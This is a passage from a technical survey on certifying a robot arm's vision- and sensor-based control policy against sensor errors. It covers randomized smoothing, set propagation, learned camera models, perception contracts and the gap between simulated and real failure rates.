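The experiments covered four simple control tasks and video games, using 10,000 noisy episodes per certificate at 95% confidence. In Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score under any attack was higher than an ordinary agent's score under an actual attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, though this may only mean that the attack was weak.

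The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 goals. The theorem allows for a worst case in which one altered reading harms everything that follows, but each round of Pong depends only loosely on the one before. Because the theorem does not account for this loose dependence, its guarantee weakens as the game gets longer.

### Certifying each command or the whole episode

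*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies individual commands as well as whole episodes. Its policies score each action in a short list. CROP averages these scores over many noisy copies of the reading and takes the action with the highest average. With the scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no error up to a certain length can change the choice. The formula for this length is the same as the classifier's, with the average scores of the best and second-best actions in place of p_A and p_B.

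If this length exceeds the sensor error at every step, the robot does exactly what it would have done with accurate sensors. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that a single step without a guarantee leaves the whole episode without one. Such steps are hard to avoid, because two actions have nearly equal scores wherever the policy is about to switch from one to the other. CROP therefore searches through every episode that could result if the uncertain steps went differently, and reports the lowest reward found. This requires an environment that responds identically every time, and the number of possible episodes can grow very rapidly. In Pong, the search gave useful limits only for small errors.

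The bench arm has continuous commands, so even a tiny sensor error changes them slightly. The builders could instead compute commands from many noisy copies of each sensor reading and send the average. If the commands lie in a range of width W and the noise has standard deviation σ, a sensor error of length b moves the average by at most about 0.4Wb/σ. For speeds between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second and an error half as large as σ, the bound is 0.2 metres per second. This bound limits how much the command changes at one step, but not where the gripper ends up.

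For whole episodes, Wu and colleagues assume an error of up to ε at each of H steps, for a total budget of ε√H. One of their certificates applies the Φ formula to a percentile of the reward. Another subtracts a penalty proportional to ε√H/σ from the average reward, and gives much looser limits. For a yes-or-no outcome with p = 0.99 and a budget of 1.41σ, the Φ formula guarantees 0.82, while the limit from the second certificate is below zero. The smallest valid penalty is half as large, and would still reduce the guarantee to 0.43.

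Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) note in *ReCePS* that CROP's certificates do not cover an adversary who reacts to the robot, whereas their own method does. It finds the lowest average reward possible for any distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the tested one, a problem standard optimisation software can solve. At 99% confidence, it guaranteed higher scores than policy smoothing on Cartpole and the video game Freeway, especially for large budgets, though the advantage shrank as σ grew. The bench arm's builders would not benefit, because the limit of Kumar and colleagues is already exact in the worst case for a yes-or-no outcome. ReCePS also covers budgets on the sum of the absolute errors. A constant bias uses up such a budget even faster, in proportion to T instead of √T.

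In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) keep the certificate from policy smoothing but change the training. They add a term to the training objective that widens the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions, so an error is less likely to reverse their order. Combining this term directly with the usual learning rule inflated the scores, so they train a reference network in the usual way and train the certified network to imitate its choices.

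With σ at 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed score for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0 on a version of Cartpole in which the policy sees the last five readings. The gains on video games were smaller. Training took about twice as long on most tasks, for example 27.9 hours of GPU time instead of 12.7 on one-goal Pong. CAMP requires discrete actions, so it is unsuitable for the bench arm. Policy smoothing is suitable because it also works with continuous commands, which Kumar and colleagues tested on a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

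### What a constant bias costs

Most sensor faults on the bench arm are not attacks. Suppose that each of d readings is too high by b at all T steps. The budget this uses is

B = b√(dT).

With b = 0.01, d = 4, σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, B is 0.28 and the guarantee is 0.82 at 200 steps. At 1,000 steps, B is 0.63 and the guarantee is 0.20. The guarantee falls below one half after 541 steps, or 27 seconds at 20 commands per second.

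This decline occurs because the theorem covers every possible policy, including one that averages its readings. The noise is fresh at every step and the bias is constant, so averaging shrinks only the noise. The bias is a twentieth of the noise in a single reading, but after 1,000 steps the averaged noise has a standard deviation of 0.0063, which is less than the bias. A badly behaved policy could then detect the bias and steer into the keep-out zone.

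### Drawing the noise once per episode

Software could instead draw one noise vector z at the start of the episode and add it to the readings at every step. Averaging the readings then cannot separate the noise from the bias, because both are constant. The following derivation uses only the argument for a single noisy input, though it does not come from the papers above.

Let h(u) be the probability of a good outcome when the readings carry a constant offset u throughout the episode. This probability already averages over everything else that varies, such as where the parts lie. The noise z is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each reading, so with accurate sensors the probability of a good outcome is p = E[h(z)]. If the sensors have a constant bias β, the total offset is z + β, and the probability becomes E[h(z + β)]. There is now one noise vector, one fixed shift and one function with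 values between 0 and 1, exactly as for a classifier. The Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore gives

E[h(z + β)] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖β‖/σ).

The formula does not include the number of steps. In the example, ‖β‖ is 0.01√4 = 0.02, and the guarantee is 0.987 for an episode of any length, provided that p is still 0.99. However, p is usually lower than with fresh noise of the same size at each step, because the noise now pushes the readings the same way for the whole episode.

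The bench arm has six encoders, each with a bias of up to 0.01 radians, so ‖β‖ is at most 0.0245 radians. To show that the arm fails in at most 1 in 1,000 episodes under every such bias, the builders need a failure rate lower than that in the test, where the noise is on and the encoders are accurate. The two kinds of noise in each row of the table give the same certificate for a 400-step episode.

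| One draw per episode, σ | Fresh draw at every step, σ | Highest permitted failure rate in the test | Failure-free episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 rad | 0.2 rad | 1 in 66 million | 198 million |
| 0.02 rad | 0.4 rad | 1 in 125,000 | 375,000 |
| 0.03 rad | 0.6 rad | 1 in 21,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.05 rad | 1.0 rad | 1 in 5,800 | 17,400 |

Fresh noise has to be 20 times larger than a single draw (the square root of 400). Noise of 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, makes a single encoder reading nearly useless. A single draw of 0.03 radians is more tolerable, and 64,000 simulated episodes would then cover every encoder bias in the range, not just the average. But the noise stays on when the arm is in use. On the base joint alone, it typically misplaces the gripper by about 2 centimetres, and by more than 4 centimetres in one episode out of 22. The arm can still place parts in the fixture only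 if the policy uses the camera to correct this error.

The certificate also requires the bias to enter only through readings that carry the noise. A real encoder fault reaches the low-level controller as well as the policy, so the software has to add the noise z before the signal splits between them. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, noise did the most damage when it reached the low-level controller.

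If the bias drifts during the episode, the builders can add both kinds of noise. Let rₜ be the drift at step t, σ₁ the size of the single draw and σ₂ the size of the fresh noise. For a drift that doesn't depend on the noise, the same argument works with ‖β‖/σ replaced by

√(‖β‖²/σ₁² + Σ‖rₜ‖²/σ₂²).

A similar method covers delay. Software could hold back every picture by an extra time drawn once per episode from an exponential distribution with mean m. Gaussian noise wouldn't work because it can be negative, and software can only lengthen a delay. A real delay of D then makes no total delay more than e^(D/m) times as likely as it was without D, so the failure rate rises by at most that factor. With m at 60 milliseconds, any constant delay up to 60 milliseconds multiplies the failure rate by at most 2.7, and about 8,100 failure-free episodes are enough for the 1 in 1,000 target. The drawback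 is that the robot runs with an average of 60 milliseconds of added delay.

### Rotated pictures and moving cameras

Adding noise to each pixel gives almost no protection against a turned camera, which changes nearly every pixel. Wang and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation, σ, of up to a tenth of the brightness range on greyscale pictures of 84 by 84 pixels. If turning the camera typically changes each pixel by σ, the error vector for one picture has length 84σ, and the guarantee is practically zero.

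Fischer and colleagues add the noise to the rotation angle instead. Their classifier rotates the picture by many random angles and returns the most common label, which gives a guarantee in degrees. The proof requires rotations to add up, so that turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 is the same as turning it by 15. This is only approximately true on a pixel grid. Each rotation interpolates new pixel values from the old ones, so rotating the picture back does not restore the original.

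To solve this, they bound the size of the discrepancy and add a layer of ordinary pixel noise, which makes the classifier insensitive to discrepancies of that size. They certified rotations of up to 30 degrees either way for half of the test pictures from a subset of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A robot with a turned camera has a further problem because it receives only the altered picture. For this case, they compute a set that contains every original that could have produced it, which is slower and gives looser limits.

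Later work extended the approach to more kinds of image change. *TSS* (2020) achieved the first useful certificates of this type on the full ImageNet collection, but lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures. *GSmooth* (2022) covers more complex changes and does about as well as TSS on blur and sideways shifts. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) varies pictures of faces in meaningful ways instead of adding noise to every pixel. In a test of labelling each pixel with a part of the face, it certified 84% of the pixels correctly at the middle noise level, compared with 27% for pixel noise.

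A camera that moves to a new position is harder to deal with than a rotated picture, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu and colleagues (2022) added noise to the camera's pose, using a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to compute the picture from each pose. For 81.7% of the test pictures, the classifier's label was provably correct for any camera movement of up to 10 centimetres forwards or backwards. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), the same group reduced the computation by working out the noise in the flat picture instead of in space. They certified about 80% of the test pictures with only 30% of the projected pictures.

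These ranges are large compared with those of exact verification, which proves the result without sampling. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the benchmark based on the same room scans uses camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues for exact methods because a certificate based on sampling can be false, though the user chooses how often this may happen and can make it rare by taking more samples. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) still describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem.

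All these image certificates cover a perception model's output for a single picture, and none covers a closed loop. Applying them to each picture in an episode would not help either. A cup's label should stay the same when the camera turns, but the command to the arm depends on where the cup is, and a turned camera gives the wrong position. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this line of work from perception to a policy's actions.

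The bench arm's builders could use the one-draw derivation for a camera that turns about its own centre. At the start of each episode, software would draw a random angle, then transform every picture in that episode as if the camera had turned by that angle. The real and added yaw then sum to one offset. With σ at 3 degrees, about 139,000 failure-free episodes would show that the arm meets its target at every yaw up to 3 degrees.

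Interpolation makes the sum slightly inexact, as with rotated pictures. The transformed picture also has an empty strip along one side, whose width reveals the added angle, so the policy could separate the added yaw from the real one and the proof would fail. The builders can fix this by cropping every picture to a central window that the strip rarely reaches, and subtracting from the guarantee the probability of a draw large enough for the strip to reach it. They cannot treat the camera's 10-millimetre position error in the same way without knowing how far away everything in the picture is.

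### What randomised training contributes

Training affects these certificates only through p, the probability of a good outcome when the noise is added. A policy trained without such noise will usually do badly with it, so p will be low and the theorem can guarantee little. Wang and colleagues advise using the same noise in training and in operation, because a mismatch lowers the reward. For the one-draw certificate, the training simulator should likewise draw the offset once per episode.

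Uniform distributions, the usual choice in domain randomisation, are a poor choice for the added noise. If the added yaw is uniform between −10 and 10 degrees, a real yaw of one degree moves 5% of the draws outside the tested range. The policy might fail at all of them, so the certified failure rate cannot be below 5%. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because its range is unbounded. The sensors' own noise cannot replace the added noise, because nobody knows its exact distribution.

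A policy that trained with noise but runs without it gets no certificate. Suppose the bench arm's policy always fails when the base encoder's offset is between 0.0080 and 0.0081 radians, and never fails otherwise. Without added noise, an arm whose real bias is in that band fails in every episode. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03 radians added to the offset once per episode, no arm fails in more than about 1 in 750 episodes, whatever its bias. But arms with perfect encoders, which would never fail without the noise, now fail at almost the same rate.

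## Enclosing the policy's actions and the robot's motion over a range of sensor settings

Set propagation doesn't need software to keep adding noise to the arm's readings, as a smoothing certificate does. The builders describe every reading the sensors could produce as one set, then calculate a second set guaranteed to contain every command the policy could give in response. If every command in the second set is acceptable, the policy is acceptable at every sensor setting in the range, including those between the settings a test would try.

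### Passing a set through a small network

Suppose a toy policy receives two readings, x₁ and x₂, and sensor errors can put each of them anywhere between −1 and 1. The first layer of the network is affine, meaning that it only multiplies, adds and shifts:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 3.

The policy then applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂). The command y = h₁ − h₂ is a speed in centimetres per second, and positive values move the gripper towards the keep-out zone.

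The simplest method tracks a separate range for each quantity. It gives a range of 0 to 3 for h₁ and 1 to 5 for h₂, and therefore −5 to 2 for y. Although y never exceeds 0, this range implies that the gripper might approach the zone at 2 centimetres per second. The upper limit is too high because the method pairs the largest h₁, which needs x₁ = 1, with the smallest h₂, which needs x₁ = −1.

A zonotope avoids most of this error by keeping track of what the quantities have in common. It writes each one as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns β₁, β₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Here x₁ = β₁ and x₂ = β₂, and the affine layer gives z₁ = 1 + β₁ + β₂ and z₂ = 3 + β₁ − β₂ with no loss. Since z₂ is always positive, it passes through the ReLU unchanged. But z₁ ranges from l = −1 to u = 3, so the ReLU may or may not cut it off. The method encloses both cases in a straight band,

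h₁ = λz₁ + μ + μβ₃, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where the new unknown β₃ covers the height of the band. With λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375, the command becomes

y = −1.875 − 0.25β₁ + 1.75β₂ + 0.375β₃,

which lies between −4.25 and 0.5. This is much closer to the truth, but still not a proof that the gripper never approaches the zone. Splitting the input set supplies one. If the builders cut the range of x₂ at zero and run the calculation on each half, the upper limits are −1.33 and exactly 0.

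The actions of policies that take images as input are harder to enclose, for two reasons. These policies contain many thousands of ReLUs, and each one that might switch adds an error that later layers can magnify. The set of possible images is also hard to describe, because turning the camera changes nearly every pixel. If each pixel can vary over its range independently of the others, the set includes images with the fixture in two places or in none, and the resulting limit on the command is too loose to be useful.

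### Training a policy for a small output set

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* avoids both problems by leaving the image-processing part of the policy out of the set propagation. The policy uses a fixed scene camera and a wrist camera. A frozen network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, turns each image into 512 numbers, and one linear layer compresses the combined 1,024 numbers to 32. A much smaller network, the only part that goes through set propagation, combines these 32 numbers with the arm's position readings and a code for the task, and outputs the next ten commands.

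The researchers first had to replace the policy's smooth activation functions with ReLUs, because a zonotope can represent a ReLU's output exactly wherever the sign of its input is certain. They also replaced an input-dependent normalisation step with one that reduces to a fixed affine map.

To choose an input set for the 32 numbers, they moved the scene camera by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre in 180 held-out states and measured how far the numbers changed. A box extending 0.240 (in standardised units) on either side of the normal values covers the change in about 95% of states.

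Set-based training includes the zonotope calculation in the training objective. At each update, the program propagates the box through the network and measures the width of the output set, which is an explicit function of the network's weights. If the average width exceeds a target, the program adds a penalty, and it keeps increasing the penalty's coefficient while the width remains too large. The rest of the objective is to imitate demonstrations, as usual.

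The reported bound comes from conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out scores, rather than from the zonotope, which is still too loose. The researchers took 200 starting arrangements of a simulated task in which the robot puts a bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer. For each start, they drew one camera shift uniformly within ±1 degree for each of three rotations and ±1 millimetre in each of three directions. They then compared the policy's commands with and without the shift in 16 stored states. The score for each start was the largest change in any command except the one that opens and closes the gripper.

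The 99% threshold is the 199th smallest of the 200 scores. If a new start and pose come from the same source as the others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 199/201, or just over 99%.

That probability is an average over repeated calibrations, so it gives a weaker guarantee than the confidence levels in the earlier section on testing. In a single calibration with 200 starts, the threshold has about a 40% chance of covering less than 99% of new cases. To be 95% confident of covering at least 99%, the researchers would have needed 299 starts, with the largest score as the threshold.

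The table gives the 99% threshold, which the paper calls a radius, for four ways of training the same policy. Thresholds are in the policy's own command units, not centimetres. Runs 1 to 3 are separate training runs, each with its own camera poses.

| Training | Median | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.191 | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 |
| Penalty for different commands from shifted and unshifted views | 0.201 | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 |
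| Adversarial training | 0.138 | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.114 |
| Set-based training | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 |

Adversarial training searches the same box for the input that changes the commands most and penalises that change. It helped, but the policy from its first run did not meet the researchers' requirement of at least 85% task success both with and without camera shifts. The requirement is needed because a policy that ignores its camera has a radius of zero even if it fails the task.

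### How much of the improvement comes from randomisation

The same study includes a separate comparison directly relevant to domain randomisation. One set of policies was trained with two-dimensional image jitter, which rotates and shifts the flat picture, and another with random camera movements of the same kind as in the test. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Randomisation in training | Without set-based training | With set-based training |
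|---|---|---|
| Image jitter | 0.301 | 0.117 |
| Matching camera movements | 0.171 | 0.101 |

Randomising the real camera pose instead of the 2D image cut the radius by 43%, and adding set-based training cut it by another 41%. This is good evidence that the right sensor randomisation makes a policy easier to bound. It also shows that the choice of randomisation matters less once training penalises the output set directly.

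Randomisation did far less to shrink the set that the zonotope calculation can prove. When the researchers calibrated the proved limits instead of the measured changes, the median radius was about 1.9 for set-based training, 17 times the measured radius. It was about 950 for ordinary fine-tuning and 687 for adversarial training, too large for those proofs to be useful. Adversarial training reduces the changes that a search can find, but not the error that accumulates in the proof.

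The compression to 32 numbers was also necessary. Set-based training on the full 1,024 numbers shrank the output set, but the best policy succeeded in only about half of its attempts, and the most tightly constrained policies never succeeded.

Results on other tasks are mixed. Across ten tasks, with one training run each, the radius was typically half as large with set-based training as with jitter alone. But the set-based policy met the 85% success requirement on only three tasks, and on one of those its radius was slightly larger than with jitter alone. On a task of putting soup and sauce in a basket, set-based training cut the radius from 0.132 to 0.048, but success fell from 60% to 30%.

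The bench arm's builders could not use the 0.111 figure unchanged, even with this policy. Their camera may turn by 3 degrees and move by 10 millimetres, and they have no wrist camera. The 99% is a probability over random camera poses, so it gives no guarantee for one workshop's misaligned camera. A guarantee for every pose would require proving that each pose in the range keeps the 32 numbers inside the box. In the tests, all 16 states stayed inside the box for 76% to 100% of starts, depending on the run.

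The radius also limits how much the commands change, not where the gripper goes. The 16 stored states come from runs with the camera in its normal position, but with a shifted camera the arm gradually moves into other states.

### From commands to motion

Under the earlier error model, eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ + δ, a limit of δ on command changes keeps the position error within δ/(1 − λ), provided that δ holds in every state the arm can reach and λ is below 1. If δ is 2 millimetres and λ is 0.9, the error stays within 2 centimetres, well inside the six-centimetre clearance in the earlier example. But checking stored states cannot show that δ holds in every reachable state, and fine-tuning does not guarantee that λ is below 1.

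Closed-loop methods calculate the motion instead of assuming that deviations shrink. They start from a set X₀ of possible states and, at each step, enclose every picture the camera could take, every command the policy could give and every state that could follow:

Xₜ₊₁ contains f(Xₜ, π(g(Xₜ, Ξ))).

These sets enclose the reachable set, which contains all the states the robot could reach. So if none of these sets touches the keep-out zone, no sensor setting in Ξ can bring the gripper into that zone during the period covered.

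Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, so any excess width compounds. If the calculation makes the enclosure 5% too wide at every step and the robot's motion never shrinks it, the enclosure is 2.7 times too wide after 20 steps and 300 million times too wide after the bench arm's 400 steps.

The calculation also allows the sensor setting to change at every step. This covers a constant camera offset, but it includes impossible cases in which the camera points 3 degrees left at one step and 3 degrees right at the next. The builders can exclude those cases by adding the offset to the state as a variable that never changes, but this gives them one more dimension to split.

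The camera model g is the hardest part to enclose because there is no simple formula for a photograph of a workbench. The robot's motion, by contrast, follows equations, and the policy is a known network.

### Pictures made of moving parts

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) build the picture from cut-out shapes. One of their test systems is Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. When the first joint turns, the picture of the first link rotates by the same angle. The picture of the second link rotates by its own angle and moves with the end of the first link.

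For each part, an existing tool called DeepG calculates upper and lower limits on every pixel as linear functions of the angles. The method layers the parts over the background to get limits for the whole picture, then passes these limits through the policy and the equations of motion. Because the pixel limits depend on a few shared angles, they exclude the worst of the impossible pictures that independent pixel ranges would allow.

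The policies were six-layer networks that took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels as input. For Acrobot and the pole-balancing task CartPole, Estornell and colleagues report that earlier methods could not enclose the robot's motion for even one step under such transformations. Their method gave useful sets several steps ahead. Calculating the pixel limits at full resolution took 26 seconds for Acrobot, and the sets tended to be looser for larger images.

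Their guarantee assumes that the scene consists of parts that move in known ways, and they consider the method best suited to simulators, where the true state is available. In the experiments, the images varied because the robot's state varied. The bench arm's builders could add camera yaw as another transformation, but a real arm is seen in perspective, with shadows and fingers that hide one another, so it does not fit a model made of stacked flat shapes.

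### Learned camera models

Another approach is to train a second network to imitate the camera by producing a picture from a state. The verifier can then propagate sets through this network and the policy together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trace this to work by Katz and colleagues in 2022 on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. Katz and colleagues' network was a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learned to produce realistic pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and two random numbers, which stood for everything else that varies between pictures.

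According to Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, such a proof has to assume that for every state and every condition of the surroundings, some choice of the generator's random numbers gives a picture within a distance ε of the real one. If this holds, a proof that allows for an extra error of ε in each picture also covers the real camera. Testing cannot confirm the assumption, because it concerns every possible picture. Ma and colleagues say that in practice it requires enough training data and a sufficiently flexible generator.

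They reduce the computation by proving safety for all values of the random numbers, but only from a random sample of starting states. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to put an upper limit on the share of other starts that might be unsafe. Even if all 2,000 sampled starts pass, their formula guarantees safety for only 97.0% of starts at 95% confidence, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit from the section on testing would give 99.85%.

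Their policies steered a simulated aircraft, a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale physical car, using greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. For the physical car, they adapted the generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs.

A GAN's random numbers make the set of pictures unnecessarily large, and they have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof over them covers. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the random numbers in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so each state produces exactly one picture. They train the model to reproduce the pixels that most influence the policy's commands, and to make the policy give the same commands as it does for real pictures.

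On four simulated systems with 96-by-96-pixel images, the resulting limits were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Over 20 steps, Geng and colleagues could determine whether the system met its requirement from 92% of starting states in CartPole, but from only 44% in a braking task with four variables. Two of those variables, brake strength and the car's basic deceleration, stayed constant during a run, as a camera offset would.

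They also found that the camera model and the policy together caused 67% to 78% of the looseness on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The share from the camera model and policy rose with the size of the starting set.

This method cannot directly answer the question about the bench arm, because a camera that gives one picture per state has only one sensor setting. Akinwande and colleagues add the variation back by giving their model, along with the state, a few inputs for physical conditions such as lighting and weather, each with a known range. Together these ranges form a box that plays the same role as Ξ.

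Their main test involves a car that has to stop before an obstacle. The state consists of distance and speed, the pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and each run lasts up to 238 steps. They divide the starting states into 10,000 cells and first look for a collision from each by simulation. They then propagate sets forwards, split the difficult cells, and finally work backwards from the collision states to find which earlier states could lead there.

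| Camera model | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey pictures | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey pictures | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New model, colour pictures | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The undecided cells in the last row include 1,822 that had not yet been analysed, and finishing the analysis would take an estimated 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The backward calculation mattered most on the grey pictures, where it settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells.

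A simulator with randomised sensors can also supply the labelled pictures needed to learn g. Akinwande and colleagues trained their camera model on simulated runs in which the conditions stayed fixed during a run and varied between runs, and the bench arm's builders use the same scheme to train their policy. In the camera model, the extra inputs adjust the brightness and contrast of whole image layers, while the state alone determines the geometry. That design suits exposure gain, but the builders would have to change it for camera yaw, which moves objects in the picture and so would have to enter alongside the state.

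All these proofs apply to the imitation camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their model matched simulated pictures not used to train it, but no theorem connects the model to a real camera.

### Limiting the sensing error first

A perception contract sets a limit on how far the sensing software's estimate may be from the truth in each state, without modelling the picture. A separate proof shows that the robot stays safe whenever the estimate is within that limit.

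The bench arm allows a small version by hand. Let e be the gripper's sideways distance from its normal path, and suppose the software estimates it as e + b, where |b| is at most B. At each step, the controller corrects a fraction k of the estimated error, so that

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k(eₜ + b) = (1 − k)eₜ − kb.

If |eₜ| is at most B, then |eₜ₊₁| is at most (1 − k)B + kB = B. A gripper that starts within B of its path therefore stays within B, even if b changes at every step.

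For a camera one metre away, a yaw of 3 degrees adds 5.2 centimetres to B and the position error adds another centimetre. The total of 6.2 centimetres exceeds the 6-centimetre clearance, so the proof fails. Reducing the yaw range to 2.5 degrees lowers B to 5.4 centimetres, and the proof succeeds (leaving out delay and encoder bias). A verifier with tighter bounds would not help at 3 degrees, because a controller that relies on such a camera really can move the gripper into the zone.

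Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, automate this process for systems too complicated to treat by hand. Their contract M assigns to each state a set of permitted estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and condition considered, the real software's estimate lies in M.
- Correctness: the robot meets its safety requirement whatever estimates in M it receives.

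The method learns the contract M from labelled examples, fitting one function for the typical estimate and another for the spread around it. It then calculates the reachable set. If part of this set leaves the safe region, the method splits the starting states, discards conditions in which the estimates are poor, and fits a new contract. It ends with either a set of conditions and a safety proof, or a case where the requirement fails.

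Because the method only compares estimates with the truth, it works with perception software of any size. In one case, an aircraft landed using a neural network that finds points on the runway and a geometric routine that turns them into a position. The aircraft's state had six variables, and the conditions were ambient light and sun angle. The process discarded some conditions close to the normal light level because sun glare hid the runway markings, but kept some darker ones in which the same sun angle made up for the low ambient light. In the other case, a drone with twelve state variables flew through gates in varying fog and light.

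In simulations under the accepted conditions, all 30 landings and all 20 drone flights met their requirements. Under the discarded conditions, 8 of 10 landings and 19 of 20 flights failed to meet them.

However, neither contract fully satisfied the conformance condition. Only 92.4% of the sampled estimates for the aircraft and 72.4% for the drone lay within the permitted sets, so the safety proofs do not cover the real software. In the 30 simulated landings, which resemble actual use more closely, 98.6% of the estimates lay within the permitted sets. One landing left the calculated reachable set but was still safe.

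Small gaps matter because an episode contains many pictures. If 1.4% of estimates fall outside the contract independently, a 400-step episode has a 0.4% chance of containing no bad estimates. If the builders want at most 1 in 1,000 episodes to contain a bad estimate, adding up the probabilities for each step gives a limit of one bad estimate in 400,000. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need to test about 1.2 million independent pictures without finding a bad estimate.

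They could instead score each episode by its worst estimate, much as the conformal method scores each start by its largest command change. Then 2,995 episodes without a miss would be enough, but with that many complete episodes they could count entries into the keep-out zone directly. A contract is more useful when still pictures are easier to collect than episodes, for example by moving a real camera and arm through known positions with nobody nearby.

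Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a version of the correctness condition that matches the hand calculation above. It requires that, from any state in a safe region, every estimate the contract allows leads to a command that keeps the robot in that region. They also used contracts in reverse to correct a driving system while it ran, which prevented failures in 33 of 45 scenarios that would otherwise have been unsafe. They suggest that the rest failed because the contract did not fully hold.

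Stronger results are possible for more restricted systems. Li and colleagues cite work by Dean and colleagues, who design controllers for linear systems with simple perception errors and prove them robust. Both contracts and these designs need a policy that estimates the state. For a policy that maps pictures directly to commands, the nearest equivalent is a limit on the commands, which the conformal radius provides.

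### Strength of the guarantee against size of the policy

The table compares the largest case for each method with what it guarantees.

| Work | Assumption about the camera | Largest case | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estornell and colleagues | Parts of the scene move in known ways | 100 × 100 colour pictures, 4 state variables, several steps | Every starting state in a set |
| Geng and colleagues | A learned model gives the right picture for each state | 96 × 96 grey pictures, 4 state variables, 20 steps | Every starting state in the cells decided, at one sensor setting |
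| Akinwande and colleagues | A learned model gives the right picture for each state and condition | 32 × 32 colour pictures, 2 state variables, 238 steps | Every starting state and condition in the cells proved safe |
| Ma and colleagues | Every real picture is close to one the model can produce | 8 × 16 grey pictures, a one-tenth-scale car | Every condition, for most random starting states |
| Li and colleagues | Every estimate stays within the contract | Perception software of any size, 12 state variables | Every starting state and condition, if the assumption holds |
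| *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* | Camera poses follow the tested distribution | Two standard image networks, ten commands at a time | Command changes only, for 99% of random starts and poses |

The methods that enclose every picture give the strongest guarantees but handle only the smallest systems. Those that handle large image networks either sample the network's behaviour or assume a limit on its errors. The type of network also affects how much can be verified. With a budget of 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network, 55 for a similarly sized network that uses attention, and 10 for a larger attention network. The larger network measured distance more than twice as accurately but was the hardest to verify. They describe efficient methods for attention as an open problem, so the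 large image-and-instruction policies from the earlier benchmark table are even further from being verified.

A direct proof for the bench arm would have to cover 24 dimensions: six joint angles, six joint speeds and twelve sensor numbers. Halving each dimension gives 16.8 million cells, which would take about 1.75 million GPU-hours at the braking study's average of 0.1 GPU-hours per cell. The braking study used a much finer grid, dividing each of its two dimensions into a hundred parts.

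The builders can prove much more if they split the policy into a network that estimates where the gripper and the fixture are and a simple controller that moves the arm. A contract proof over the arm's motion then needs no pictures. The proof covers every sensor setting for which the estimate's error stays within its limit, and the builders can use their tests to check that limit. They give up some of the flexibility of a policy that learns directly from pictures, and they have to choose this design before training begins.

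## Carrying a simulated bound over to the real robot

Suppose the bench arm's policy completes its 2,995 simulated test episodes without a failure. The limit of 1 failure in 1,000 then applies to the simulated arm. Randomising the sensors covers part of the difference between that arm and the real one. For example, the real camera may be turned by 2 degrees, and the test included settings like that. The remaining difference comes from what the simulator gets wrong even when its sensor setting matches the real one, such as joint friction, flex in the camera post or reflections on the bench.

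### How the gap adds to the failure rate

The same policy produces one probability distribution of episodes in the simulator and another on the real arm. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference in the probability of any single event:

d = max over events A of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|.

One such event is the gripper entering the keep-out zone. The two probabilities of that event therefore differ by at most d, which gives

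p_real ≤ p_sim + d.

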